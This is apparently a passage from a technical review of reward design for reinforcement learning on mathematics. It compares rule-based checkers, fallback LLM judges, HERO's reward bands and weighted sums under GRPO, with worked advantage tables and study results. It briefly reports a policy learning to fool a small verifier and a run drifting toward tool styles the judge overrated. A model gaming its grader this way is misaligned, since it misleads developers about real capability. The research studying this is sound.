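In the group of eight responses from the first section, four were correct, and the check accepted two of them. The judge now reads the other six. If it accepts the two correct answers and rejects the four wrong ones, the rewards are four 1s and four 0s, and the advantages are +1 and −1, as with an error-free grader. Training no longer discourages the two correct responses that the check had rejected. The table shows this case and some with worse outcomes.

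| What the judge accepts | Accepted responses in the group | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct answer | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Both correct answers | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Both correct answers and a wrong one | 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

If the judge recovers only one of the two correct answers, training discourages the other more strongly than before, with an advantage of −0.77 instead of −0.58. The higher average reward increases the penalty for each remaining false negative. If the judge also accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as much as the correct ones, but the group as a whole still moves the policy toward correct answers.

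The effect is larger on problems the policy rarely solves. If one of eight responses is correct and the check rejects it, the group provides no training signal. If the judge then accepts that response, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Recovering such answers may be the most useful thing a fallback judge can do. But a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers will also accept at least one in about 34% of groups where all eight responses are wrong, assuming its mistakes are independent. In most of these cases, a single wrong answer gets the +2.65, whereas with the check alone the group would not have affected the policy.

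Many training systems discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones, so that every group in a batch provides a signal. *SearchArt* uses this filter, and so do Zhang and colleagues in their reinforcement learning runs. The filter would normally remove a problem on which every response is wrong, but if the judge mistakenly accepts even one of them, the problem stays in the batch and provides a misleading signal.

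### Systems that use a fallback judge

The largest documented example is INTELLECT-3, an open model with 106 billion parameters whose training included 21,200 mathematics problems. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) found that rules alone produced a "non-negligible fraction" of false negatives (correct answers marked wrong), so a second model rechecks every answer that Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, rejects. Some of the problems come from Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics datasets for Math-Verify.

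Senghaas and colleagues call this second model an LLM judge, but it is CompassVerifier-7B, a fine-tuned verifier. INTELLECT-3 is therefore good evidence that the fallback design works at scale, but not that a general-purpose model is accurate enough for mathematics. Senghaas and colleagues also combined Math-Verify with an unnamed LLM judge for 29,300 science problems.

NVIDIA offers this design ready-made in NeMo Gym. NVIDIA's *Task Verification* describes a mathematics environment, math_with_judge, that uses the Math-Verify library and adds an LLM judge for edge cases. Xiao (2026), in *Dissecting NeMo Gym*, lists it as a check with a judge as fallback, and counts 13 of NeMo Gym's 34 graders as using an LLM judge in some way.

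Another of these graders can optionally ask the judge to compare the two answers again with their positions swapped, which would suit a fallback judge. Some judges favour whichever answer is in a particular position in the prompt, and NVIDIA says the second pass is for detecting this bias. It doubles the number of calls for the answers it rechecks.

Zhang and colleagues use gpt-5.6-luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as the fallback judge and prompt it without fine-tuning. Among these systems, it is the closest match to a frozen general-purpose judge, but it provides limited evidence about training. They do not specify whether they used the judge in training, evaluation, or both, and a rule-based verifier graded the mathematics problems in the training set, so the judge may have affected the reward only in search tasks, or not at all.

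A component in a company's library also doesn't prove that the company's main models depend on it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the training of a model with 550 billion parameters. Its section on reinforcement learning lists mathematics among many environments, but does not describe a fallback reward or explain how the grader compared answers. The judge that NVIDIA does describe for mathematical answers is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model used to select fine-tuning data for a specialised teacher model. The judge compared worked solutions with reference answers, and NVIDIA kept the solutions it marked correct. DeepSeek had used a judge for the same purpose.

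## How can a judge's graded score be added without overriding the check?

A judge can return a score instead of a yes or no, and the score can distinguish between responses that the rule-based check marks the same. Simply adding that score to the check's verdict risks reinforcing responses that the check rejected. Developers can prevent this by ignoring the scores of rejected responses, or reduce the risk by keeping the reward of every rejected response well below that of every accepted one. Either way, the judge can do little for a correct answer that the check wrongly rejected, which is the problem the fallback design addresses.

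### What a score adds

With rewards of 0 and 1, a solution that goes wrong in its last line scores the same as one that never addresses the problem, and a group in which every solution fails the check provides no training signal. Tao and colleagues argue that this leaves the hardest and most informative problems underused.

When every response in a group is wrong, a graded score can rank a near miss above an irrelevant response, so training can move the policy towards the near miss. The score can also favour the clearest solution in a group with only correct responses. Both benefits depend on what the score measures. If the grader overrates fluent writing, training on a group of eight wrong answers makes the policy write more fluent wrong answers.

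### The flaw in a weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the two graders is to add them:

reward = c + w × s

Let c be the check's reward, s the judge's score and w the judge's weight. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe what can go wrong in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small software tools. Each tool has a Python function and a schema, a structured description that tells another model the function's name and inputs. A rule-based check tested whether the function named in the schema existed in the code, a second model tried to answer test questions with the tool, and a frozen Qwen3-30B judged the tool's quality, with w = 0.5.

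If the schema names a function that doesn't exist, the tool is unusable and scores 0 on both the check and the test questions. But the judge may still give it credit for its code. If the judge's score is 0.4, the total reward is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Whether this matters depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO reinforces any response whose reward is above the average. Suppose that one of eight tools works and earns 1.2, six fail and earn 0, and one fails but earns 0.2 from the judge. The average is 0.175, so the broken tool that earned 0.2 gets an advantage of about +0.06. If no tool works and the other seven earn 0, the average is only 0.025 and that tool's advantage rises to +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get. If two tools worked, the average would be above 0.2 and training would discourage the broken tool.

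Tam and colleagues say they learned this from a run that went wrong. The share of tools that failed the structural check had fallen to 2.6% by the fifth training step, then jumped to 23.9% and 28.6% in the next two. The policy had started writing several helper functions per tool, and the schema often named one that was missing. The judge's prompt described well-decomposed code as good, and a missing function only halved the judge's score.

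However, the run is weak evidence that the 0.2 caused the failure. According to the same paper, the system ended failed attempts before the judge scored them, so tools from those attempts can't have received the partial reward. The judge may have contributed indirectly by rewarding the multi-function style in tools that passed. The failure also appeared right after a scheduled update to the model that tried out the tools, although Tam and colleagues found that this model's accuracy had barely changed. The arithmetic is still a good reason to avoid an unrestricted sum.

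### Gating and tie-breaking

One remedy is a gate, which sets the judge's score to zero whenever the check fails:

reward = c × (1 + w × s)

With a yes-or-no check, a rejected response earns 0 and an accepted one earns between 1 and 1 + w. Tam and colleagues also suggest using the judge only to break ties among responses that pass. The gate and the tie-breaker can produce different rankings when passing responses can earn different amounts from the check. With a gate and a judge weight of 0.5, a tool that answers 60% of the test questions and gets a perfect score from the judge earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 from these two terms, while a tool that answers 90% and gets 0.3 from the judge earns 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. A tie-breaker would rank the second tool higher, because it would use the judge's score only if both tools answered the same share of questions.

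Under both remedies, the judge no longer helps with groups in which every response fails. These groups provide no training signal, just as with the check alone.

A bigger drawback is that a strict gate cannot correct false negatives. If the check rejects a correct answer because of its notation, the reward stays 0 whatever score the judge gives. The gate uses the judge's score only for accepted answers, whereas the fallback design uses it only for rejected ones. A strict gate therefore suits checks whose rejections are reliable, such as a test for whether a function exists, but is a poor fit for mathematical answers that a program often misjudges.

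When every response in a group passes, any difference in their scores puts some correct responses below the group's average. If the judge gives two of eight correct responses the same high score and the other six the same lower score, the six get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the rejected answers in the first section's example. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantage at −0.58 however small the difference in scores is. A developer who only cares about correct answers may prefer to leave such groups without a signal.

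Tam and colleagues also corrected the judge by setting its score to 0 in code when the named function is missing, stating this rule in its prompt, and adding examples of bad tools with their proper scores. Enforcing the rule in code is safer than relying on the prompt, which the judge may not follow. Their final system keeps the judge's score as a separate reward with its own coefficient, and gives no reward unless it finds both code and a schema in the response. But it still gives half the judge's score when the schema and the code disagree, which is more lenient than the paper advises.

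### HERO gives each verdict its own band

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method that Tao and colleagues developed at Meta, keeps the scores of rejected responses but limits their effect. It computes the rewards for a group as follows:

1. Run the rule-based check on every response.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Separate the accepted responses from the rejected ones.
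4. Rescale the scores within each set, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. Map the rescaled scores to a narrow band around 0 for rejected responses and around 1 for accepted ones.
6. Multiply all rewards in the group by a weight that depends on how much the scores vary.

If s is a response's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in its set, the rescaled score is

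u = (s − min) / (max − min + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward before weighting is

−α + 2αu for a rejected response

1 − β + 2βu for an accepted response

With α = β = 0.1, rejected responses earn between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward model can reorder responses within a band but can't move a response from one band to the other.

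The table applies this to the group from the first section, in which four of eight responses are correct and the check accepts two of them. The reward model's scores are invented, and the group's weight is 1.

| Response | Check | Score | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | Accepts | 8 | 1.100 | +1.93 | +1.73 |
| B, correct | Accepts | 5 | 0.900 | +1.48 | +1.73 |
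| C, correct | Rejects | 7 | 0.100 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| D, correct | Rejects | 4 | 0.025 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| E, wrong | Rejects | 5 | 0.050 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| F, wrong | Rejects | 2 | −0.025 | −0.63 | −0.58 |
| G, wrong | Rejects | 1 | −0.050 | −0.68 | −0.58 |
| H, wrong | Rejects | −1 | −0.100 | −0.80 | −0.58 |

Response C is correct and has the second-highest score in the group, but the check rejected it, so its reward can't exceed 0.1. Training still discourages it, though less than before. Response D is also correct, but training discourages it more than the incorrect response E. With these bands and eight responses, every rejected response has a negative advantage as long as the check accepts at least two. HERO therefore reduces the penalty for many false negatives without removing it. A fallback judge that recognised C as correct would have raised its reward from 0 to 1.

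The weight in the last step is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores in the group, σ̄ is its running average during training, and k sets how sharply the weight rises. Tao and colleagues reason that a problem has more to teach if its responses differ widely in quality. The paper's appendix gives the settings for the experiments as w_min = 0.4, w_max = 3.0 and k = 6. A group with an average spread then has a weight of 1.7. If the spread is half a point above the average, the weight is about 2.9, and half a point below it is about 0.5.

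### What GRPO's division does to the bands and weights

The narrow bands are meant to keep the reward model's contribution small, but their success depends on whether the implementation divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does.

When the check rejects every response in a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the limit that the band was supposed to impose. Suppose the check had rejected all eight responses in the table. All rewards would then lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the reward model alone would determine their order. Without the division, response A would have an advantage of about +0.09, compared with +0.85 in the mixed group, so the update would be small, as intended. With the division, A's advantage would be +1.45, not far below its +1.93 in the mixed group, because the standard deviation is small too. Reducing α to 0.001 would make almost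 no difference, since it would shrink the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the weight. Multiplying every reward in a group by w multiplies both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation by w, so w drops out of their ratio. *GDPO Group reward Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization*, a set of notes on another method for combining rewards, shows the same effect in a small example, where two responses with rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 2.

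Tao and colleagues name GRPO as their algorithm but do not say whether they kept the division. They report that the weights raised the average on ordinary mathematics tests from 60.8% to 62.0%. The score on HardVerify-Math, the 250 hard-to-check problems from Xu and colleagues, rose from 69.4% to 73.2%. If they had applied the formula as written and kept the division, the weights could not have caused these gains. They may have dropped the division, or they may have multiplied the advantages instead of the rewards, as the paper's name for the step, "variance-aware advantage reweighting", suggests. The HardVerify-Math gain could also be due to chance, because 3.8 points on 250 problems is only nine or ten answers.

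Anyone who reimplements HERO should settle both questions deliberately. Multiplying the advantages by the weights after normalisation preserves the weights with or without the division, but updates from all-rejected groups stay small only if the division is left out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out.

Large updates from all-rejected groups can be useful when one of the rejected answers is correct and the reward model ranks it first, because HERO can then strongly reinforce a correct answer that the check missed. But if all eight answers are wrong, training strongly reinforces whichever one the reward model scores highest.

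The reward model ranked responses well on average but unreliably in some groups. Tao and colleagues measured how often it scored an accepted response above a rejected one from the same group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, but 13.7% of groups were between 0.4 and 0.6. The responses came from training on easily checked problems, and the check's verdicts were treated as correct, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model ranks responses in groups where the check rejects everything.

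A separate experiment shows why the scores need limits. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model as the only grader, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and was close to zero by step 150. Training with the same reward model remained stable on easily checked problems.

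### What HERO gained in training

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, after briefly fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They used AceMath-RM-7B, which specialises in mathematics, as the reward model and the version of Math-Verify packaged with verl as the check. They compared three sets of 2,000 training problems, one easy to check, one hard to check, and one an even mixture. They generated a solution to each problem and ran the check on it. If the solution failed, the problem went into the hard-to-check set, so that set probably includes some problems that were hard to solve rather than hard to check.

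The table gives average accuracy in percent on four ordinary mathematics benchmarks and on two whose answers are hard to check: HardVerify-Math and a set of about 750 textbook questions. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the ordinary benchmarks and 47.1% on the hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Check alone | Prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone | HERO |
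|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Ordinary | 56.4 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Ordinary | 55.1 | 47.4 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Mixture | Ordinary | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Mixture | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. Its best result on the hard-to-check tests, 66.3%, came from training on problem​s that the check handles well. With that training, it beat the check alone by 9.2 points, compared with 2.3 points after training on hard-to-check problems. This suggests that most of the gain came from the extra information in the scores and little from correcting false negatives. Tao and colleagues similarly explain that HERO works best when the check is accurate and often accepts, because the bands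 then separate good responses from bad ones.

An ablation by Tao and colleagues supports scoring rejected responses. They trained on the easily checked problems, using graded rewards in one band, both bands or neither.

| Responses with graded rewards | Ordinary tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rejected only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Accepted and rejected | 62.0 | 73.2 |

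Grading only the accepted responses, which is close to what a gate or tie-breaker does, gave the smallest gain. Grading only the rejected ones helped about twice as much. This suggests that a strict gate discards the more useful scores, at least in mathematics and with this reward model.

On easily checked problems, widening the bands by raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 59.4% on the ordinary tests and from 73.2% to 68.6% on HardVerify-Math. On the mixture, an α of 0.1 did better than 0.05 or 0.2. This fits the idea that the reward model should have more influence where the check is less informative, but the differences are small. A 72-billion-parameter reward model was not clearly better than the 7-billion one, scoring 0.8 points higher on the ordinary tests and 1.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math.

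The same paper also tested weighted sums. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, accuracy on HardVerify-Math was between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as with the check alone (61.0%). However, AceMath's scores aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, and Tao and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled them before adding. If they didn't, a 10-point difference in score would outweigh the check's result even with a weight of 0.9 on the check. The lack of clear improvement may therefore be due to poor scaling rather than to a problem with weighted sums in general.

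The results are also less consistent than the averages imply. Much of the 9.2-point lead comes from HardVerify-Math, where the model answered each of the 250 problems only once. With a second policy, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, HERO again had the best averages, but after training on easily checked problems, it led the check by only 2.3 points on the hard-to-check tests (32.6% against 30.3%). On HardVerify-Math, it scored lower than the check (28.4% against 31.6%).

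HERO's scorer, AceMath, is a reward model trained on mathematics problems with known outcomes, so these results apply to frozen general-purpose judges only by analogy. AceMath gives finely graded scores, but a general-purpose judge on a five-point scale would give many responses the same score, and the rescaling would exaggerate the remaining differences. If the judge gave seven rejected responses a 3 and the eighth a 4, the rescaling would put the seven at the bottom of the band and the eighth at the top.

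The paper does test a general-purpose judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but as a replacement for the check. On the hard-to-check tests, the judge gained 5.4 points over the check alone after training on easily checked problems and 4.4 after training on the mixture. HERO gained 9.2 and 5.2, so an ordinary prompted judge achieved more than half of HERO's improvement in both cases. Tao and colleagues did not combine this judge with the check, so the experiment can't show whether bands and graded scores are better than a fallback design with the same model.

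### A general-purpose judge in a weighted sum

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They used Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a frozen judge and added its preferences to an ordinary correctness reward.

Kwok and colleagues first had to deal with coarse scores. When a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score and normally outputs the most likely one. They instead average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability is split mainly between 15 and 16, the result might be 15.4. On pairs of attempts at computer tasks, a conventional judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, while the averaged scores produced no ties.

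Removing ties can introduce wrong rankings. In one case study, Kwok and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect attempt 100 times. A conventional five-point judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the other 88. With 20 levels and averaging, the judge scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and the incorrect one higher 23 times. As a reward, the second method gives a more useful training signal on average, but it sometimes pushes the policy in the wrong direction when a tie would have left it unchanged.

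For reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen3-8B on the MATH dataset with GRPO and 16 responses per problem. The judge compared the reasoning in pairs of responses from the same group. Each difference in scores became a probability that one response was better than the other, and averaging these probabilities gave each response a preference between 0 and 1. Kwok and colleagues then standardised the preferences within the group, so that they had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and computed

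reward = correctness + format + 0.1 × standardised preference

Averaged over three runs, training with this reward took about 10% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy as training with correctness and format alone, which the paper reports as 1.1 times the sample efficiency. The saving is only in the number of steps, and each step now also includes the judge's comparisons.

This is a weighted sum without a gate, but the judge's weight of 0.1 is small enough to protect the check's verdict. In a group of 16, two standardised preferences can differ by at most about 5.7, so the judge can separate two responses by at most 0.57. If a correct answer earns 1 and both responses have the same format reward, a wrong answer can't overtake it. When every answer in a group is wrong, the judge still reinforces some of them. Kwok and colleagues intended this because they wanted a training signal early in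 the run, when whole groups often fail. If the format rewards in such a group are equal, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the weight, as with HERO's bands, and the judge would have as much influence at a weight of 0.1 as at 1.

The judge's contribution is also too small to make up for a false negative in a mixed group. A wrongly rejected answer could gain at most about 0.39, and only if the judge strongly preferred it to all 15 others. To get both benefits, a developer could first have a fallback judge correct the check's verdicts, then use scores to rank responses with the same verdict. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Kwok and colleagues tested that combination.

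## Does adding a judge produce a better trained model?

Adding a judge probably improves the trained model, but not by much. In the clearest test of a frozen general-purpose judge as a fallback, the policy trained with the judge scored 2.3 points higher on average than one trained with the check alone. Fine-tuned verifiers in the same role have produced gains of about two to four points in most experiments and losses in a few. A simple model of random grading errors predicts even smaller gains, because the judge's false positives cancel much of the benefit of the correct answers it recovers. But that model doesn't account for how a check's errors cluster on particular problems.

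### The test with a frozen judge

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without chat training, on the DeepscaleR problems. In one run, Math-Verify alone checked the answers. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small judge from their static tests, rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected. Both runs used the same settings, with GRPO, eight responses per problem and 1,024 problems per batch. The table gives accuracy in percent.

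| Test | Before training | Check alone | Check, then frozen judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 37.5 | 41.2 | +3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.5 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 | +5.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | +2.3 |

Reinforcement learning with the check alone adds 14 points over the base model, and including the judge adds another 2.3. The judge's contribution is small by comparison, but it is more than the improvement from training with the check on a much larger dataset. An earlier model, trained from the same base on a tenth as many problems, and easier ones, averaged 53.2%, only 1.8 points less than the run with the check alone. Huang and colleagues also report that the gap between the two graders did not close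 with more training.

The AIME and Minerva Math tests account for nearly two thirds of the average gain. The AIME has only 30 problems, so its 5.1-point gain is about one and a half problems, although the score is an average over 32 attempts at each. But AIME answers are whole numbers, so a policy can gain little by writing them differently. The policy trained with the judge therefore seems to have solved more of these problems.

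### Gains with fine-tuned verifiers

Huang and colleagues also report gains on harder mathematics problems and on general science, but those runs used a fine-tuned verifier. The gains therefore provide little evidence about whether an off-the-shelf model would have helped, especially on Skywork-OR1, where the small frozen judge did badly in the static test.

The next table gives training results for fallback designs from Huang and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, whose verifier is called TinyV. Scores are averages over several mathematics tests, except for WebInstruct-Verified, which is scored by accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

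| Training problems | Second grader | Type | Check alone | With second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Frozen | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepscaleR | general-verifier | Fine-tuned | 55.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepscaleR | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | general-verifier | Fine-tuned | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned | 58.7 | 55.5 |
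| WebInstruct-Verified | general-verifier | Fine-tuned | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned | 41.4 | 35.9 |
| Big-Math (Qwen2.5-7B) | TinyV | Fine-tuned | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Big-Math (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | TinyV | Fine-tuned | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The poor results all come from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which the policy learned to fool. Without it, every comparison favours the second grader. The largest gain, 3.6 points, is in general science, where Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers. (GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so this is a difference of about seven.)

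Verifiers that were more accurate in a static test did not reliably produce better policies. On the DeepscaleR answers that Math-Verify rejected, general-verifier had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.70 and 0.50 for the frozen judge. However, the policy trained with general-verifier scored 57.0%, and the one trained with the frozen judge scored 57.3%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for xVerify, another fine-tuned verifier, which is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the policy by only 0.8 points when used as the reward.

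In TinyV, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 graded answers to output "True" or "False" without reasoning first. They then trained two policies on 5,000 problems selected because a rule-based check rejects some correct answers to them. These conditions favour a second grader. Most of the average gain comes from their own test, HardVerify-Math, where the two policies improved by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

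Xu and colleagues graded only HardVerify-Math with a language model. They graded the other three tests with the rule-based check, which may understate the benefit of TinyV on those tests. A policy trained with TinyV has less reason to write answers in the form that the check accepts, so the check may mark some of its correct answers wrong.

### Replacing the check is a different change

Unlike a fallback judge, a judge that replaces the check can reject answers that the check would have accepted, and this can make the policy worse. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, trained three small Qwen3 models with either a symbolic check or GPT-4o as the only grader. They report these accuracies, in percent:

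| Policy | GSM8K, check | GSM8K, judge | MATH, check | MATH, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6 | 64.2 | 42.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 77.4 |

On GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers, policies trained with the check scored five to eight points higher than those trained with the judge. This makes sense if the check makes almost no mistakes and the judge makes some. The MATH results are harder to interpret. With the check, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 13 points below the much smaller one, which looks more like a failed run or a grading fault than a normal effect of rule-based rewards. Zhang, Ma and colleagues say the judge rates each response for correctness but don't mention a reference answer. If GPT-4o had none, its task was much harder than a fallback judge's.

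### How far to trust the gains

Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) from each run. Picking the best of many checkpoints exaggerates the score, because the best one is partly the luckiest. This inflates both runs' scores, but not necessarily equally, since a run whose scores fluctuate more has higher peaks. Huang and colleagues also don't report the spread across repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much two runs with the same grader would differ. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each took about three days on 32 high-end GPUs.

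Every policy in the table of fallback results is a Qwen2.5 model. This is typical of the field, as 44 of the 46 policy-training studies that Gupta and Joshi count use a Qwen model. Other models can react differently to errors in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with no rewards reversed and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%. A policy more sensitive to such errors might therefore gain more from the correct answers a judge recovers, or lose more from the wrong ones it accepts.

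Some Qwen models were probably trained on the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Leaked problems can't easily explain why training with one grader produces higher scores than training with another, because both policies start from the same model, but they do make the scores a weaker measure of reasoning.

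A second grader probably helps when the policy doesn't learn to fool it, since two research teams consistently found gains across several datasets. The evidence for a frozen judge comes from only one pair of runs, so the 2.3-point difference suggests a modest gain but isn't a reliable estimate of its size.

### What random errors do to the learning signal

The quantity J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ from the first section helps explain why a more accurate reward can change so little. Here ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false negative rate. Let a be the share of responses to a problem that are correct, and suppose errors are random, so that every correct response is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong one is equally likely to be accepted.

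1. A correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺.
2. The average reward in the group is a(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − a)ρ⁺, which equals ρ⁺ + aJ.
3. Relative to this average, a correct response earns (1 − a)J and a wrong one earns −aJ.

With an error-free grader, the results in the last step would be 1 − a and −a. Random errors therefore multiply the average learning signal by J, which weakens it but doesn't reverse it unless J is negative.

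GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses then becomes J/σ in large groups. From this they derive how the probability b of a wrong response changes during training:

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the step size. If J is positive, wrong responses become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J stays above zero, errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", the accuracy it eventually reaches. Xu and colleagues also proved, under somewhat different assumptions, that false negatives reduce how far the policy moves in each step.

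In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the judge raised J only from 0.86 to 0.88. Without the division by σ, the learning signal therefore grows by about 2%. On a dataset such as MATH, where the check misses fewer correct answers, the same judge would weaken the signal.

With the division, the effect depends on how good the policy is. The table shows the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses for the example's check and judge, with groups of eight.

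| Share of responses that are correct | Check alone | Check, then judge | Error-free grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.86 | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| 60% | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 1.77 | 1.93 | 2.33 |

This judge slightly weakens the signal on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, even though it raises J. False positives add variation to rewards that would otherwise be mostly 0, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage. The judge strengthens the signal by 9% on problems that the policy usually solves.

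The judge that Huang and colleagues used was more careful than the one in the example, but its effect on J was about the same. If half of the responses in their static test on DeepscaleR were correct, the measured precision and recall imply that adding the judge raised J from about 0.93 to 0.95.

### Experiments with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. They graded each program with unit tests, then randomly reversed some verdicts. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs per setting. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8%.

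| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved clearly whenever J was positive, even with a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs. Raising J from 0.7 to 1.0 added 2.2 points. At that rate, an increase of 0.02 would add about 0.15 points. This comparison between programming and mathematics is crude, but it suggests that a small rise in J would add little.

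J doesn't fully determine how well the policy trains. In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives lowered the policy's score by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. The division by σ explains at least part of this difference. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the average gap in advantage for groups of eight is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. A fallback judge reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so an increase in J may help less than it seems, particularly early in training.

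It is also doubtful that errors affect only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues trained for 1,410 steps and say they can't tell where the runs would have ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, injecting both kinds of error and increasing the number of responses per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more compute. More responses per problem are not the same as more training steps, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it counts against the hope that more compute can make up for a bad grader.

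The theory predicts a lasting loss if training penalises the policy for drifting from its initial version. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, while the policy still gives some wrong responses. A lower J weakens the reward signal, so training settles closer to the initial policy and final accuracy is lower. Huang and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so it can't explain their result.

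### When errors cluster on certain problems

A rise in J of 0.02 seems too small to explain a gain of 2.3 points. Chance and the choice of checkpoints may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a check's errors are concentrated on certain problems rather than random.

In an extreme version of the earlier example, the check accepts every correct answer on 86% of the problems and none on the other 14%. The judge accepts the correct answers on half of that 14%, and it accepts 5% of wrong answers on every problem.

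| Problems | Share of all problems | J, check alone | J, check then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check recognises correct answers | 86% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Only the judge recognises them | 7% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Neither recognises them | 7% | 0.00 | −0.05 |
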